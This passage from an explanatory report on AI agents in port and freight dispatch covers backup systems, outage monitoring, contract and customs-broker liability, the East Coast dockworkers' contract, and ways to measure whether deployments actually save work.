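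Drills also help employees keep their manual skills. Nagoya could work from paper because it had employees who remembered the old methods, but they will eventually retire. Dispatchers who only approve an agent's bookings may forget how to make bookings themselves, so a company could have each dispatcher book by hand one day a month. New employees need this practice most because they may never have worked without the agent.

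A dispatcher working by hand also needs information that the failed system normally supplies. A terminal needs a recent offline copy of yard positions, and a haulier needs a list of open jobs with container numbers, appointment times, last free days, drivers' phone numbers and customer contacts. A program can save this list every hour to a computer that stays off the company's main network. The copy should show when it was saved, because a dispatcher may otherwise trust an appointment that changed two hours ago.

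A second model supplier helps when the failure lies with the first. Suppose each supplier's service is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the two fail independently, both are down for

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours = 0.22 hours,

or about 13 minutes a year. The real figure would be higher if both rent computers from the same cloud company, or if the haulier's own internet connection fails. The second model also has to be ready. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so the company should regularly run both on the same past orders and compare the results. Keeping the guardrails and the log outside the model means that they stay in place after a switch.

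Switching to a second model would not have helped with the 40 appointments if that model had read the same outdated arrival time. It also would not have reopened the gates at Nagoya, where the port's own system failed.

### Outage monitoring at Tuas

Faster diagnosis can shorten an outage. At Nagoya, seven and a half hours passed between the stoppage and the discovery that the attack had encrypted every server. PSA Singapore, which operates Tuas, the world's largest fully automated container terminal, is working with the network company Cisco on a platform to speed up such diagnoses. *Cisco and PSA advance smart port resilience* (Strong, 2026) reports that the platform will combine live performance data from the port's applications, equipment and networks in one view. AI will map which services depend on which systems, identify the likely root cause and recommend a repair to technical staff.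 If truck appointments stopped appearing, for example, staff might use the map to trace the problem to a failed database several systems away.

The platform will also flag unusual network traffic, and PSA hopes eventually to use it to predict outages. It is still a proof of concept, which PSA will first try in the Living Lab in the port's second phase. There are no results yet on how many outages it prevents or how often it identifies the wrong cause. Cisco's estimate that downtime costs an average organisation $300 million a year is a poor guide to the possible savings, because Cisco sells products meant to reduce downtime and the figure equals the upper estimate of what NotPetya cost the whole Maersk group.

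Monitoring of this kind checks for systems that have failed or slowed down. Every server and connection would have looked healthy while the agent was booking 40 appointments for the wrong day. To detect that mistake, the monitoring would also have to check the dispatch records, for example by counting the appointments for ships that have not yet berthed.

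## Legal responsibility and labour agreements

After the 40 useless appointments, the drayage company owed four outside hauliers $800 for cancelled hires. It might refuse to pay because no employee had agreed to hire anyone. That defence would probably fail under the United Nations' proposed rules for such contracts.

### When an agent's acceptance binds its user

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. It covers computer systems that can act without a person's review, whether or not they always give the same answer to the same input, so it applies to a fixed pricing formula as well as a language model. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on it in December 2024 (reprinted in UNCITRAL, 2024). In *From Code to Consent*, Kern explains that such a text is needed because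 companies that trade across borders need an AI system's declarations to be legally valid, and national laws handle this in different ways.

Suppose a freight broker has told its agent to pay at most $2,400 for a truck, and the agent accepts $2,460. Under Article 5, the contract is not invalid merely because no person looked at it. Article 7 attributes the acceptance to the person who uses the system for that purpose, here the broker, not the model's supplier. The broker can't avoid this by showing only that the result was unexpected, so it probably owes the carrier $2,460.

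Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an agent's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. If the agent offers $24,000 for the same trip, any carrier would see that it was a mistake. A carrier offered $2,460 has no reason to suspect one, because it cannot see the broker's ceiling.

The first condition could work against companies that keep careful records. If a broker's log shows that its agent has previously given a price per unit instead of the total, as GPT-4o-mini sometimes did, a carrier could argue that the broker should have expected it to happen again. Keeping the log is still worthwhile, but the broker has to act on what it finds there.

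The opening of Article 7 is probably the most useful provision for regular business partners, because it lets them agree in advance how to attribute an automated action. A broker and its carriers could agree that any rate above $1,836 counts only after a named employee confirms it. An approval gate in the broker's own software gives less protection, because the carrier doesn't know about it and may rely on an acceptance that the gate failed to stop. The agreement could also require a particular login or key for every booking. Without that requirement, two companies might argue for months over who "used" an agent that a thief had taken over.

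Article 6 protects contracts that depend on changing data. For example, a rate tied to a published diesel index is not invalid just because the final figure was not available when the agents made the contract.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting model clauses for such agreements on behalf of the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The 28 May 2026 version of their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

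#### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later explained that the airline did not allow this.

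Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars, the difference between the two fares. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected that. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal found the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 dollars for negligent misrepresentation.

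The case concerned a false statement, so it applies more closely to an agent that gives a customer wrong information than to one that accepts a bad rate. Suppose a forwarder's agent tells an importer that free time ends on Friday, when it ends on Wednesday. If the importer collects the container on Friday, it owes two days' demurrage, or $600 at the Maersk rate in the earlier example, and could try to recover it from the forwarder on the same reasoning. Still, a small-claims decision about a bereaved passenger is a weak guide to a dispute between two freight companies. A court might well expect an experienced importer to check the date on the terminal's website.

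### Customs work that needs a licensed broker

In the US, only licensed brokers may do customs work for others, though importers who handle only their own goods need no licence. *Part 111—Customs Brokers* (eCFR, 2026) requires an individual applicant to be a US citizen, at least 21 years old and of good moral character, and to have scored at least 75% in an exam. A corporation needs at least one officer who is a licensed broker. An AI agent cannot qualify for a licence, so when the work is for others it can only assist a licensed broker.

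The reserved work, called customs business, includes preparing documents in any format for filing with the customs authority, CBP, even if the preparer neither signs nor files them. It does not include merely transmitting data that a company has received for transmission. In a ruling, CBP notes that the Court of International Trade has called the definition "very broad". CBP also cites a 2009 case, well before today's language models, in which a service bureau asked whether it could hire an unlicensed contractor to use character-recognition software.

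#### CBP's 2026 ruling on AI tools

On 16 January 2026, CBP applied the definition to a foreign online platform that had no broker's licence and sold several automated services to importers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms* describes the results.

| Service | CBP's position |
|---|---|
| Connecting importers, and the documents they upload, with licensed brokers | Allowed, because the platform has no part in deciding what the broker needs for the entry |
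| Acting as go-between for the importer's power of attorney to the broker | Not allowed |
| Reading shipping documents and filling in the entry form | Customs business |
| Suggesting a six-digit tariff code | Allowed as general information |
| Suggesting an eight- or ten-digit code to a customer who has hired a broker through the platform | Customs business |
| Submitting the form that registers a new importer | Customs business |

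The tariff code determines the duty on the goods. Its first six digits follow an international system and the rest are specific to the United States, so the longer code is almost ready to use on the entry form. CBP also considered the connection to a real shipment. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, describes this part of the ruling more cautiously, as a finding about an AI system that the company was "potentially" deploying in ways that influence filings.

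Under the ruling, an unlicensed forwarder's agent can read a commercial invoice to find out where a truck should take the goods. But if the agent then copies the value and description into Form 3461 for the customer, the forwarder is probably conducting customs business. Blocking the agent from writing to customs forms would be easy, and safer than instructing it to be careful.

The platform's location was also a problem, because customs business must take place within the customs territory of the United States. The regulation doesn't mention servers, so a licensed broker whose agent runs in a foreign data centre would be wise to ask CBP how the rule applies.

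#### Responsible supervision and control

A licensed broker may delegate work but must exercise "responsible supervision and control" over it. The regulation defines this as the degree of supervision needed to ensure the broker handles its customs business properly. It lists 13 factors that CBP may consider, including employees' training and instructions, the share of transactions that CBP rejects, how often a licensed broker audits the work, and whether enough licensed brokers are available for consultation.

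These rules are written for work done by employees. An agent does not meet the rules' common-law definition of an employee, and software does not appear in any of the factors. But a broker can easily apply several of the factors to an agent by measuring its reject rate, recording its instructions and having a licensed person audit a sample of its entries. The supervision rule does not require a licensed broker to read every entry.

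UPS seems to depend on that flexibility. PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026) reports the company's own figures for packages on which duty was due. In March 2025, UPS cleared 21% of 13,000 such packages a day without manual intervention. By September, it cleared 90% of 112,000 a day that way. People handled about 10,300 packages a day before and 11,200 after, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 2,700 to 100,800 a day. The quality of the later audits therefore matters far more now. UPS's figures don't include the share of entries that were wrong, which a regulator would want to know.

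According to International Trade Today's *NCBFAA Says AI a 'Natural Evolution,' Brokers Should Maintain Central Role* (2026), the brokers' trade association asked CBP in May to confirm that using digitisation software under a broker's supervision is not in itself customs business, and that brokers may use other companies' automation tools. It wants CBP to ask who directs and supervises the preparation of an entry, whatever tools the broker uses. The association also insists that brokers should remain central to the process. Its members have an interest in that, but the position fits the existing rules, which hold a broker strictly responsible for what employees do within their jobs.

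#### New checks from January 2027

Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026) describes a rule that will give brokers more to verify from 5 January 2027. Foreign importers will have to be validated under CTPAT, CBP's supply-chain security programme, or use a broker that is. Validation involves a visit by CBP officers. Before listing a client as a US importer in a filing, a broker must examine records such as corporate charters and financial statements, and keep them for five years. Forms 3461 and 7501 will have a new box for the importer's status.

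An agent could collect these documents, but ticking the box takes some judgement. One way to qualify is to be at least 51% owned by beneficial owners who are US citizens or permanent residents. A beneficial owner is someone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. Suppose a citizen who runs the company owns 40%, a permanent resident with no say in the business owns 12%, and a foreign investor owns the rest. An agent that adds the first two shares gets 52% and ticks the box. But the permanent resident is not a beneficial owner, so the share that counts may be only 40%.

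Mistakes are also becoming more expensive for customs brokers. The licensing law has capped penalties at $30,000, but CBP is revising its guidelines so that it can also pursue brokers under the general customs penalty law.

CBP has also tightened the requirements for the importer's registration form. Clark Hill (2026) explains that the email address and telephone number on the form must be the importer's, not the broker's. Brokers should not send information that they know or should know is false, misleading or unverified. CBP began enforcing this on 18 September 2026, and an importer with wrong data could lose the number it needs to bring in goods. Zhang and colleagues found that document-reading software tends to fill in blank fields, so an agent might enter the broker's email address because it appears in the thread and looks plausible.

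#### Dangerous goods and container weights

Errors in declarations of dangerous goods or of a container's verified weight are riskier than a wrong email address, because people rely on these declarations when they stack, lift and drive the container. Under Article 10 of UNCITRAL's model law, a company that breaks a legal rule does not escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system. A shipper who must declare a weight is therefore still responsible for doing so when an agent fills in the form.

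The agent should copy a container's weight from a weighing record and leave the field empty if it finds none. An estimate from similar containers would look normal on the form but could be several tonnes out. For dangerous goods, the person who approves the declaration needs to see the supplier's original description, because the agent's summary may omit the detail that makes the cargo hazardous.

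### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The company that owes money to its customer or partner is often not the one whose software failed. The same can happen with customs duties. Brokers must warn their clients in writing that an importer of record who pays the broker still owes US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) if the broker does not pass the money on. If a broker's AI agent loses the payment instruction, the importer has to pay CBP and then recover the money from the broker.

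Under the US rule on demurrage billing, a shipping line loses the charge if its billing agent leaves the free-time dates off an invoice. The rule does not protect an importer whose own agent or drayage company failed to book a truck, although the importer may have a claim against the drayage company if that company was at fault.

When an AI agent sends a container to the wrong place, liability depends on the transport contract, its governing law and who should have checked the destination. A drayage company that changed the address without calling the customer would be in a weaker legal position than one that has a record of the call.

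The drayage company may hope to recover the loss from its AI supplier. Suppose it pays the supplier $2,000 a month, and their contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees. If the agent hands a container worth $1 million to a thief, the company can recover at most $24,000, or 2.4% of the value. The $2,300 loss from the useless appointments falls below the cap, but the company would still have to show that the supplier broke the contract. If the supplier promised only access to a language model, it may not have done so.

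A small haulier is unlikely to negotiate a much higher liability cap. It may have more success asking for access to the supplier's logs and for notice before the supplier replaces the model. Without these, the haulier would struggle to show whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or its own customer records.

Contracts between companies do not settle who is liable when someone gets hurt. Article 7 attributes actions only between the parties to a contract, and an injured driver normally isn't bound by a liability cap that the haulier and the supplier agreed on. In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Hauliers signing contracts now can't count on it because it is only a proposal.

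UNCITRAL's model law does not affect other rules on how companies design, commission and operate automated systems, so AI and cybersecurity laws may add further duties. An operator has to check the EU's AI Act, its NIS2 cybersecurity directive and the US Coast Guard's cyber rules separately for each system, because the same law may not cover both software that moves cranes and software that books truck slots.

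### The dockworkers' contract on the US East and Gulf Coasts

A system can satisfy all these laws and still break a labour agreement. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts belong to the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and their employers negotiate through the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). ILA (2025) announced that nearly 99% of its voting members had approved the current contract, which runs until 30 September 2030. The contract does not cover the ports of Los Angeles or Long Beach.

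USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. Employers may still install remotely operated rail-mounted and rubber-tyred yard cranes, but each one needs at least one operator while the terminal is serving both ships and trucks. This minimum applies to cranes that employers deploy after the contract's signing, and existing rail-mounted cranes keep their present staffing.

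ABB gives a figure of 25 automated stacking cranes per operator, while the contract requires at least one operator per crane. The top basic wage has been $54 an hour since October 2026, so staffing 25 cranes would cost $54 an hour in basic wages at ABB's ratio and $1,350 an hour at the contract's minimum.

#### How a terminal gets approval for new technology

An employer must complete a set procedure before it even buys new equipment or software.

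| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Employer and local union negotiate after written notice | 120 days, including a possible trial of about 30 days |
| Heads of the joint technology committee review a local agreement | Up to 30 days |
| If there is no local agreement, the committee tries to resolve it | 30 days |
| If the committee fails, the case goes to arbitration | Within another 30 days |
| Arbitrator decides | Within 30 days of the end of arbitration |

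A local agreement can therefore take up to 150 days, and a dispute up to 210 days plus arbitration, unless the parties extend the deadlines. The result applies to only one terminal. Another terminal in the same port must repeat the procedure, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. For minor technology that changes neither jobs nor hours, the committee's heads decide within 15 days. A routine update to an AI model might qualify for this faster process, but an update that gives an agent a new task probably would not.

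The union can demand an independent audit of any technology that has been through the procedure. A terminal that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for the port's workers. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, which would cost a busy terminal far more.

#### What each side argued

The employers' main argument was that most ports have little new land, so terminals have to move more cargo through the sites they already have (USMX, *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future*, 2024). When talks stalled in November 2024, USMX (2024) accused the union of trying to restrict technology that some ports had used for nearly two decades.

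The union, the ILA, gave its members a different account of the talks. It said that it supports modernisation when this increases volumes and efficiency, and that management had brought up semi-automation after promising to leave it out. In Railway Age's *Rail-Mounted Gantry Cranes at Center of Port Labor Talks Impasse*, the union argues that the term "semi-automated" is misleading because the rail-mounted cranes do 95% of their work automatically.

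That figure comes from the union, but it is plausible for cranes that need a person only for the final inches of a move. It doesn't show how many jobs such cranes eliminate, since a terminal that handles more containers may need more people elsewhere. The employers can't prove the gains they expect either, given the lack of data that GAO found.

After the vote, union president Harold Daggett claimed "full protections against automation". The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* contrasts this with press reports of a compromise that allows new technology as long as it does not affect jobs. The contract's text is closer to a compromise, because the union won several bans but cannot block other technology indefinitely under the arbitration rule.

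#### Whether the contract reaches dispatch software

The arguments were mostly about cranes, but the clause that matters most for AI agents covers clerks and checkers. These dockworkers record and verify containers, and the clerks' work includes entering data in terminal operating systems and appointment systems. Companies bound by the contract "shall not use automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical functions.

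The ban is hard to apply literally. The contract's next sentence requires employers to bring technology that affects clerks' work to the joint committee, and names character recognition, appointment systems and new terminal operating systems as examples. All of these automate clerical work to some degree. If the ban covered every such program, the committee would have nothing to discuss. An arbitrator might read the ban as covering only software that replaces a clerk, not software that assists one, but the contract doesn't make that distinction.

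The contract binds shipping lines, terminal operators and stevedores (companies that load and unload ships) if they belong to USMX or one of its member associations, or if they sign up to the contract. It normally doesn't bind drayage companies, forwarders or freight brokers.

| Use of software | Likely position under the contract |
|---|---|
| Haulier's agent requests a slot on the terminal's portal | Allowed, since outside companies enter their own requests |
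| Terminal's agent validates the request and enters it in the operating system | Clerks' work |
| Terminal's agent corrects an EDI file and uploads it | Clerks' work |
| Terminal's agent makes a stowage plan | Clerks' work, even with a computer |
| Terminal's agent calculates storage days for demurrage | Clerks' work |
| Cameras read container numbers at the gate | Needs the committee, and a clerk must still confirm every move visually in real time |
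| Shipping line's agent quotes freight rates from an office | Probably outside the ban, because the listed tasks are those of a waterfront terminal |

A stowage agent like Qingdao's would therefore cause a direct conflict at a terminal in Savannah or New York, although the terminal's customers could use agents for every booking. The terminal could not resolve the conflict by moving the planning to an office in another state, because even if technology makes it possible to do covered work elsewhere, the employer must keep it in the port area and give it to ILA members. A shipping line or terminal also can't pass such work to a subsidiary that doesn't employ ILA members.

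Clerks could also find out fairly easily if software had quietly taken over their tasks. Each terminal must give certain clerks a read-only account that shows who has opened or changed information in the terminal operating system. If an agent had entered 300 appointments overnight, those clerks could see the entries the next morning and ask for an audit.

A haulier's agent may send a request within a second, but the haulier has to wait for a clerk to confirm the details before they enter the terminal's system.

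## Measured results of deployments

A study can show whether AI has made port dispatch faster or cheaper only if it measures the whole job, including the wait for a terminal's clerk and the work that other companies do. Most published results cover a single step at one company or come from surveys that ask managers about their progress.

### A survey of 103 people in the port industry

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, carried out one such survey with Terminal Industry Committee 4.0 (TIC4.0), an association of terminal operators and their suppliers. *AI commercial returns questioned* (Bylett, 2026) reports that the survey drew 103 responses worldwide. Of the companies that replied, 44% were scaling up AI applications or were further along, and 62% were using or exploring AI to extract information from shipping documents. Uncertain returns were the most common obstacle,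 named by 41%, ahead of data quality (32%) and systems integration (30%). Only 18% confirmed a better customer experience.

The 62% figure combines use with exploration, so a forwarder that processes every arrival notice with AI counts the same as one that has only watched a vendor's demonstration. Another BCG survey, from January 2026, counted the stages separately. It found that about 40% of logistics providers had moved beyond pilots, but only about one in ten had scaled AI across their core operations (BCG, *AI Is Already Moving the Logistics Industry Forward*, 2026). The sample included 84 people at logistics providers, so one in ten is about eight respondents.

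If the 103 respondents were a random sample, the 44% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. But people interested in AI are probably more likely to answer, and some respondents may work for suppliers. Respondents also have a commercial reason to sound advanced, since more than 40% of the cargo owners in the January survey consider a logistics provider's AI capabilities when choosing a partner. Bylett reports that the gap between adoption and returns is widening, but the published percentages cover a single point in time, so they can't show a trend.

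Many respondents had not deployed AI widely enough for customers to notice, so the 18% who reported an improvement do not imply a failure rate of 82%. If all of them were among the 44% who were scaling AI or had got further, about 41% of that group saw an improvement.

The survey is better evidence of the industry's worries than of what AI has achieved. BCG found similar doubt in 2026 among executives at 30 large logistics companies. AI was a strategic priority for 97% of them, but only 13%, or four people, reported a measurable financial impact. With so few respondents, the true share could be from about 5% to 30%. A company that didn't record its costs before introducing AI would also have no measurable impact to report. BCG attributes the weak results to deployment rather than the technology, but it advises companies on deployment and so has a commercial interest in that explanation.

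A large survey sample does not guarantee reliable results. The 2,000 respondents in Terminal Industries' *2026 State of the Yard Survey Report* (2025) are AI simulations of people in the United States and Canada.

### Results claimed by Chinese ports

Chinese ports and authorities publish more specific figures. The following ones come from Bylett's article.

| System | Claimed change | Starting value | Source | What is missing |
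|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo-Zhoushan logistics platform | Cargo preparation time down 50% | Not given | Chinese government | When the clock starts and stops |
| Same platform | Order processing time down 66% | Not given | Chinese government | Number and type of orders |
| Same platform | Average transport cost down 6.7% | Not given | Chinese government | Distances, fuel prices, share of road and rail |
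| AI systems at Shanghai International Port Group | Time to resolve equipment faults down 20% on average | Not given | The port group | Number of faults, and how often they recur |

Qingdao reported how many hours its planners used to need, so the claimed multiples could be checked. Without a starting value, a 66% cut in order processing time could mean going from three hours to one or from three minutes to one. Even a two-hour saving would matter little if the container then waited two days for a truck.

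Likewise, the Shanghai figure doesn't mean a 20% gain in cargo handled. If a crane is out of order 2% of the time and technicians resolve each fault 20% faster, its downtime falls to 1.6% and its availability rises from 98% to 98.4%. That may well be worth having on a busy quay.

The 6.7% fall in transport costs is the result most relevant to cargo owners. It would save about $20 on a $300 trip. It is also the result that other changes could most easily explain, because cheaper fuel or a shift from trucks to trains would lower the average cost even if the platform had no effect.

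China's transport ministry has also announced 22 AI applications for ports and shipping: nine for safety, ten for efficiency and three for cutting carbon emissions. Selection for a government list shows official support but is little evidence of performance. The China Ports Association (2026) describes what two port projects on the ministry's first list of "AI plus transport" projects are meant to do. One, led by a company in Xiamen, is developing cooperating agents to help port machinery line up precisely at the end of a move. Its planned products include vision models, labelled data and draft standards.

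The other is at a conventional container terminal in Shanghai's Pudong district and covers yard planning, equipment maintenance, security and management decisions. The operator, Shanghai Pudong International Container Terminals (2026), reports that its maintenance agent now monitors all its equipment for faults and that the terminal uses a forecast of incoming containers. It also mentions a gold medal at an invention exhibition and says it has shared its experience with more than ten sister companies. It gives no figures for how often the forecast is right or how much crane time the maintenance agent has saved.

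Before-and-after figures are common outside China too. *YILPORT Gebze boosts RTG productivity* (Strong, 2026) reports a 21% rise in yard crane productivity at a Turkish terminal after it deployed optimisation software from Kaleris. If a similar terminal without the software had improved by 8% over the same months, perhaps because both yards were less crowded, the gain due to the software would be closer to 12% (1.21 / 1.08 ≈ 1.12).

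### What C.H. Robinson's accounts show

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker whose AI agents quote prices and collect tracking updates by phone, is a better case because it must publish audited annual accounts and quarterly figures. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes automating tasks from the first quote to the customer's payment so that the company can handle more freight without hiring proportionally more staff.

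In October 2026, C.H. Robinson announced agents for ocean freight, air freight and customs brokerage. According to ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026), a quote used to take up to three days for an ocean shipment and up to a day for air cargo, and now takes two to three minutes. The earlier times are for the slowest quotes, not the average. The agents had produced more than 80,000 quotes for over 3,600 customers, but the article doesn't report how many quotes led to shipments or how many needed correction by staff.

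The company's accounts show more about the effect on costs. C.H. Robinson (2026) reported the following results for its two main segments in the first half of the year. The third row is revenue minus purchased transportation, which is mostly payments to carriers.

| First half of 2025 → first half of 2026 | North American surface transport | Global freight forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 5,283 → 4,732 (−10.4%) | 4,469 → 3,767 (−15.7%) |
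| Revenue | $5,787m → $6,541m (+13.0%) | $1,573m → $1,561m (−0.7%) |
| Revenue after paying for transport | $851m → $900m (+5.9%) | $372m → $351m (−5.7%) |
| Personnel expenses | $321m → $334m (+4.2%) | $176m → $158m (−10.1%) |
| Operating income | $308m → $335m (+8.9%) | $94m → $93m (−1.7%) |
| Operating income as a share of revenue | 5.3% → 5.1% | 6.0% → 5.9% |

Revenue per employee rose by 26% in North America, but this is a poor measure of productivity because it rises with freight rates. A broker might charge a customer $2,000 for a load and pay the carrier $1,800. If rates rise and the broker charges $2,500 and pays $2,300, revenue per employee goes up by 25% for the same work. The broker still keeps $200, but that is now 8% of revenue instead of 10%, so a lower margin isn't evidence that the AI failed either.

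Revenue after transport costs is less sensitive to this. It rose per employee by 18% in North America and 12% in forwarding. These gains fit the double-digit productivity increases the company expected for 2026, according to Quartr's *C. H. Robinson (CHRW) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, though the company may define productivity differently.

#### How much could the market explain?

Market conditions alone seem unlikely to explain the North American figures, although they could in a volatile freight market. If they did, each employee would have handled the same number of loads as before. The total number of loads would then have fallen by 10.4%, in line with headcount, and the broker would have kept 18% more on each one. If the total instead stayed the same, each employee handled about 12% more loads.

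The forwarding result is weaker evidence. The company's income had fallen, and businesses often cut staff when that happens. The cuts also came before the October announcement. The agents must have been working for some time to produce 80,000 quotes, but it is unclear how many of the 702 jobs had already been cut when the agents started.

Even a real productivity gain might not come from AI. C.H. Robinson's restructuring programme combines automation with office closures, and the company expects some people to leave through normal turnover. Headcount also leaves out any work that has moved to contractors. Selling a business can distort comparisons too. When C.H. Robinson reported a 10.8% fall in headcount for the third quarter of 2025, it attributed its lower personnel expenses mainly to the sale of its European road transport business, along with cost cutting and higher productivity. That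 sale closed in February 2025, so it can't explain the further 10.8% fall between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

The savings were also smaller than the fall in headcount suggests. Personnel expenses in North America rose, partly because of $18 million in restructuring costs. Excluding restructuring costs from both years, personnel expenses fell by only about 1%, although the segment had 10% fewer employees, so the average employee cost about 10% more. Higher bonuses might explain this, or the company may have kept its more experienced and better-paid staff.

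C.H. Robinson's revenue rose 29.5% in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin was 5.1%, in line with a year earlier, according to FinancialContent's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) reports upbeat Q3 2026* (2026). STAT Times' *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (2026) reports that adjusted gross profit per tonne of air freight rose 28.5%. An agent that quotes faster might win better-paying cargo, but scarce aircraft space could also raise profit per tonne. To separate the two effects, the company would have to compare teams that received the agents early with similar teams still waiting for them.

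### When 90% automation saves 42% of the work

Companies often report their automation rate, the share of jobs that software completes without a person. This rate can rise while the remaining jobs become harder. For example, if a haulier handles 900 routine containers and 100 difficult ones, and an agent completes all the routine ones, the automation rate is 90% and staff are left with only the difficult containers.

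| Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 900 routine jobs | 10 minutes each, 150 hours | 1 minute each to check, 15 hours |
| 100 difficult jobs | 30 minutes each, 50 hours | 45 minutes each, 75 hours |
| Repairing 27 of the agent's mistakes | None | 60 minutes each, 27 hours |
| **Haulier's total** | **200 hours** | **117 hours** |
| Extra work for terminals and customers | None | 100 hours |
| **Total for everyone** | **200 hours** | **217 hours** |

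The difficult jobs take longer because the dispatcher first has to find out what the agent has already booked and promised. The haulier still saves 83 hours, or about 42%, which may justify the cost of the software. But a manager who expected 90% would have cut far too many staff, and those who remained would spend most of the day on difficult jobs.

The extra 100 hours arise if the agent sends three more messages per container and each takes someone at another company two minutes to answer. The haulier's records wouldn't show this work. Chin, Distler and colleagues argue in *How Southeast Asia Logistics Gain from Aggregating AI Opportunities* that most AI tools improve one company's operations, and that their output loses precision when it reaches a partner's manual process. If the agent does create this extra work, part of the haulier's saving is work moved to its partners, who then have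 reason to start ignoring the messages.

Growth in volume can also use up the time saved, as at UPS, where people ended up handling slightly more customs packages a day than before.

### Comparing terminals with and without an agent

The Beer Game experiments could replay the same customer demand with different agents. A port has only one version of each week, so a fair test needs a comparison group that goes through the same weather, holidays and freight market. If a haulier introduces an agent at one terminal and not at a similar one, the estimated effect is

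(after − before, with the agent) − (after − before, without it).

Suppose trucks at the first terminal used to take 80 minutes from joining the queue to leaving the gate, and now take 68. At the second, the time fell from 78 minutes to 71. The agent's estimated effect is −12 − (−7) = −5 minutes, or five of the 12 minutes saved at the first terminal. This assumes that times at both terminals would have changed by the same amount without the agent. Several months of earlier data can show whether they usually do.

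A company that wants the agent at every terminal can still measure its effect by introducing it in stages, provided the company chooses the order of the terminals at random.

| Terminal | January–February | March–April | May–June | July–August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| B | People | People | Agent | Agent |
| C | People | People | People | Agent |

In March and April, B and C show what would probably have happened at A without the agent. Starting with the terminal whose manager is keenest would spoil the comparison, because that terminal may already be improving. With only three terminals, a strike at one could also outweigh any effect of the software. A larger group of hauliers or terminals would give a much more reliable answer.

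The haulier should choose its measures before the test starts, or it will be tempted to report only those that improved.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Truck turn time | From joining the queue to leaving the gate, including the slowest 10% of visits | Starting the clock at the gate leaves out the queue |
| Demurrage and detention per container | Divide by all containers, including those with no charge, and count the days as well as the dollars | A tariff increase looks like worse dispatching |
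| Wrong dispatches per 1,000 jobs | Compare original orders with gate and delivery records | Counting only complaints misses silent errors |
| Human minutes per job | Include checking, repairs and overtime, and divide by all jobs | Dividing only by automated jobs leaves out the hard ones |
| Costs shifted to partners | Count their extra calls, messages, waiting time and unused slots | The haulier's records contain only its own work |

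Every container assigned to the agent has to stay in the agent's group, even if a dispatcher takes over partway. If the haulier counted those containers in the human group, the agent's group would be left with the easy jobs and the agent would appear faster than it is.

Competition for appointments can also distort the result. Suppose a haulier's agent finds ten more good slots a day by checking the booking site every minute, and ten containers from other hauliers get worse slots. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of 20 slots, although the port as a whole has gained nothing. The terminal's average turn time for all trucks would show the lack of overall gain.

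A trial needs many containers to show whether an agent reduces rare errors. If dispatchers send 1% of containers to the wrong place and the agent sends 0.5%, a trial that randomly assigns containers to one or the other needs about 4,700 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A haulier with 1,000 containers a day would reach that number in less than two weeks, but it should run the trial longer because one changed web page can cause 40 errors in a morning. A haulier with 40 containers a day would need 235 working days, and its supplier may well have replaced the model by then.
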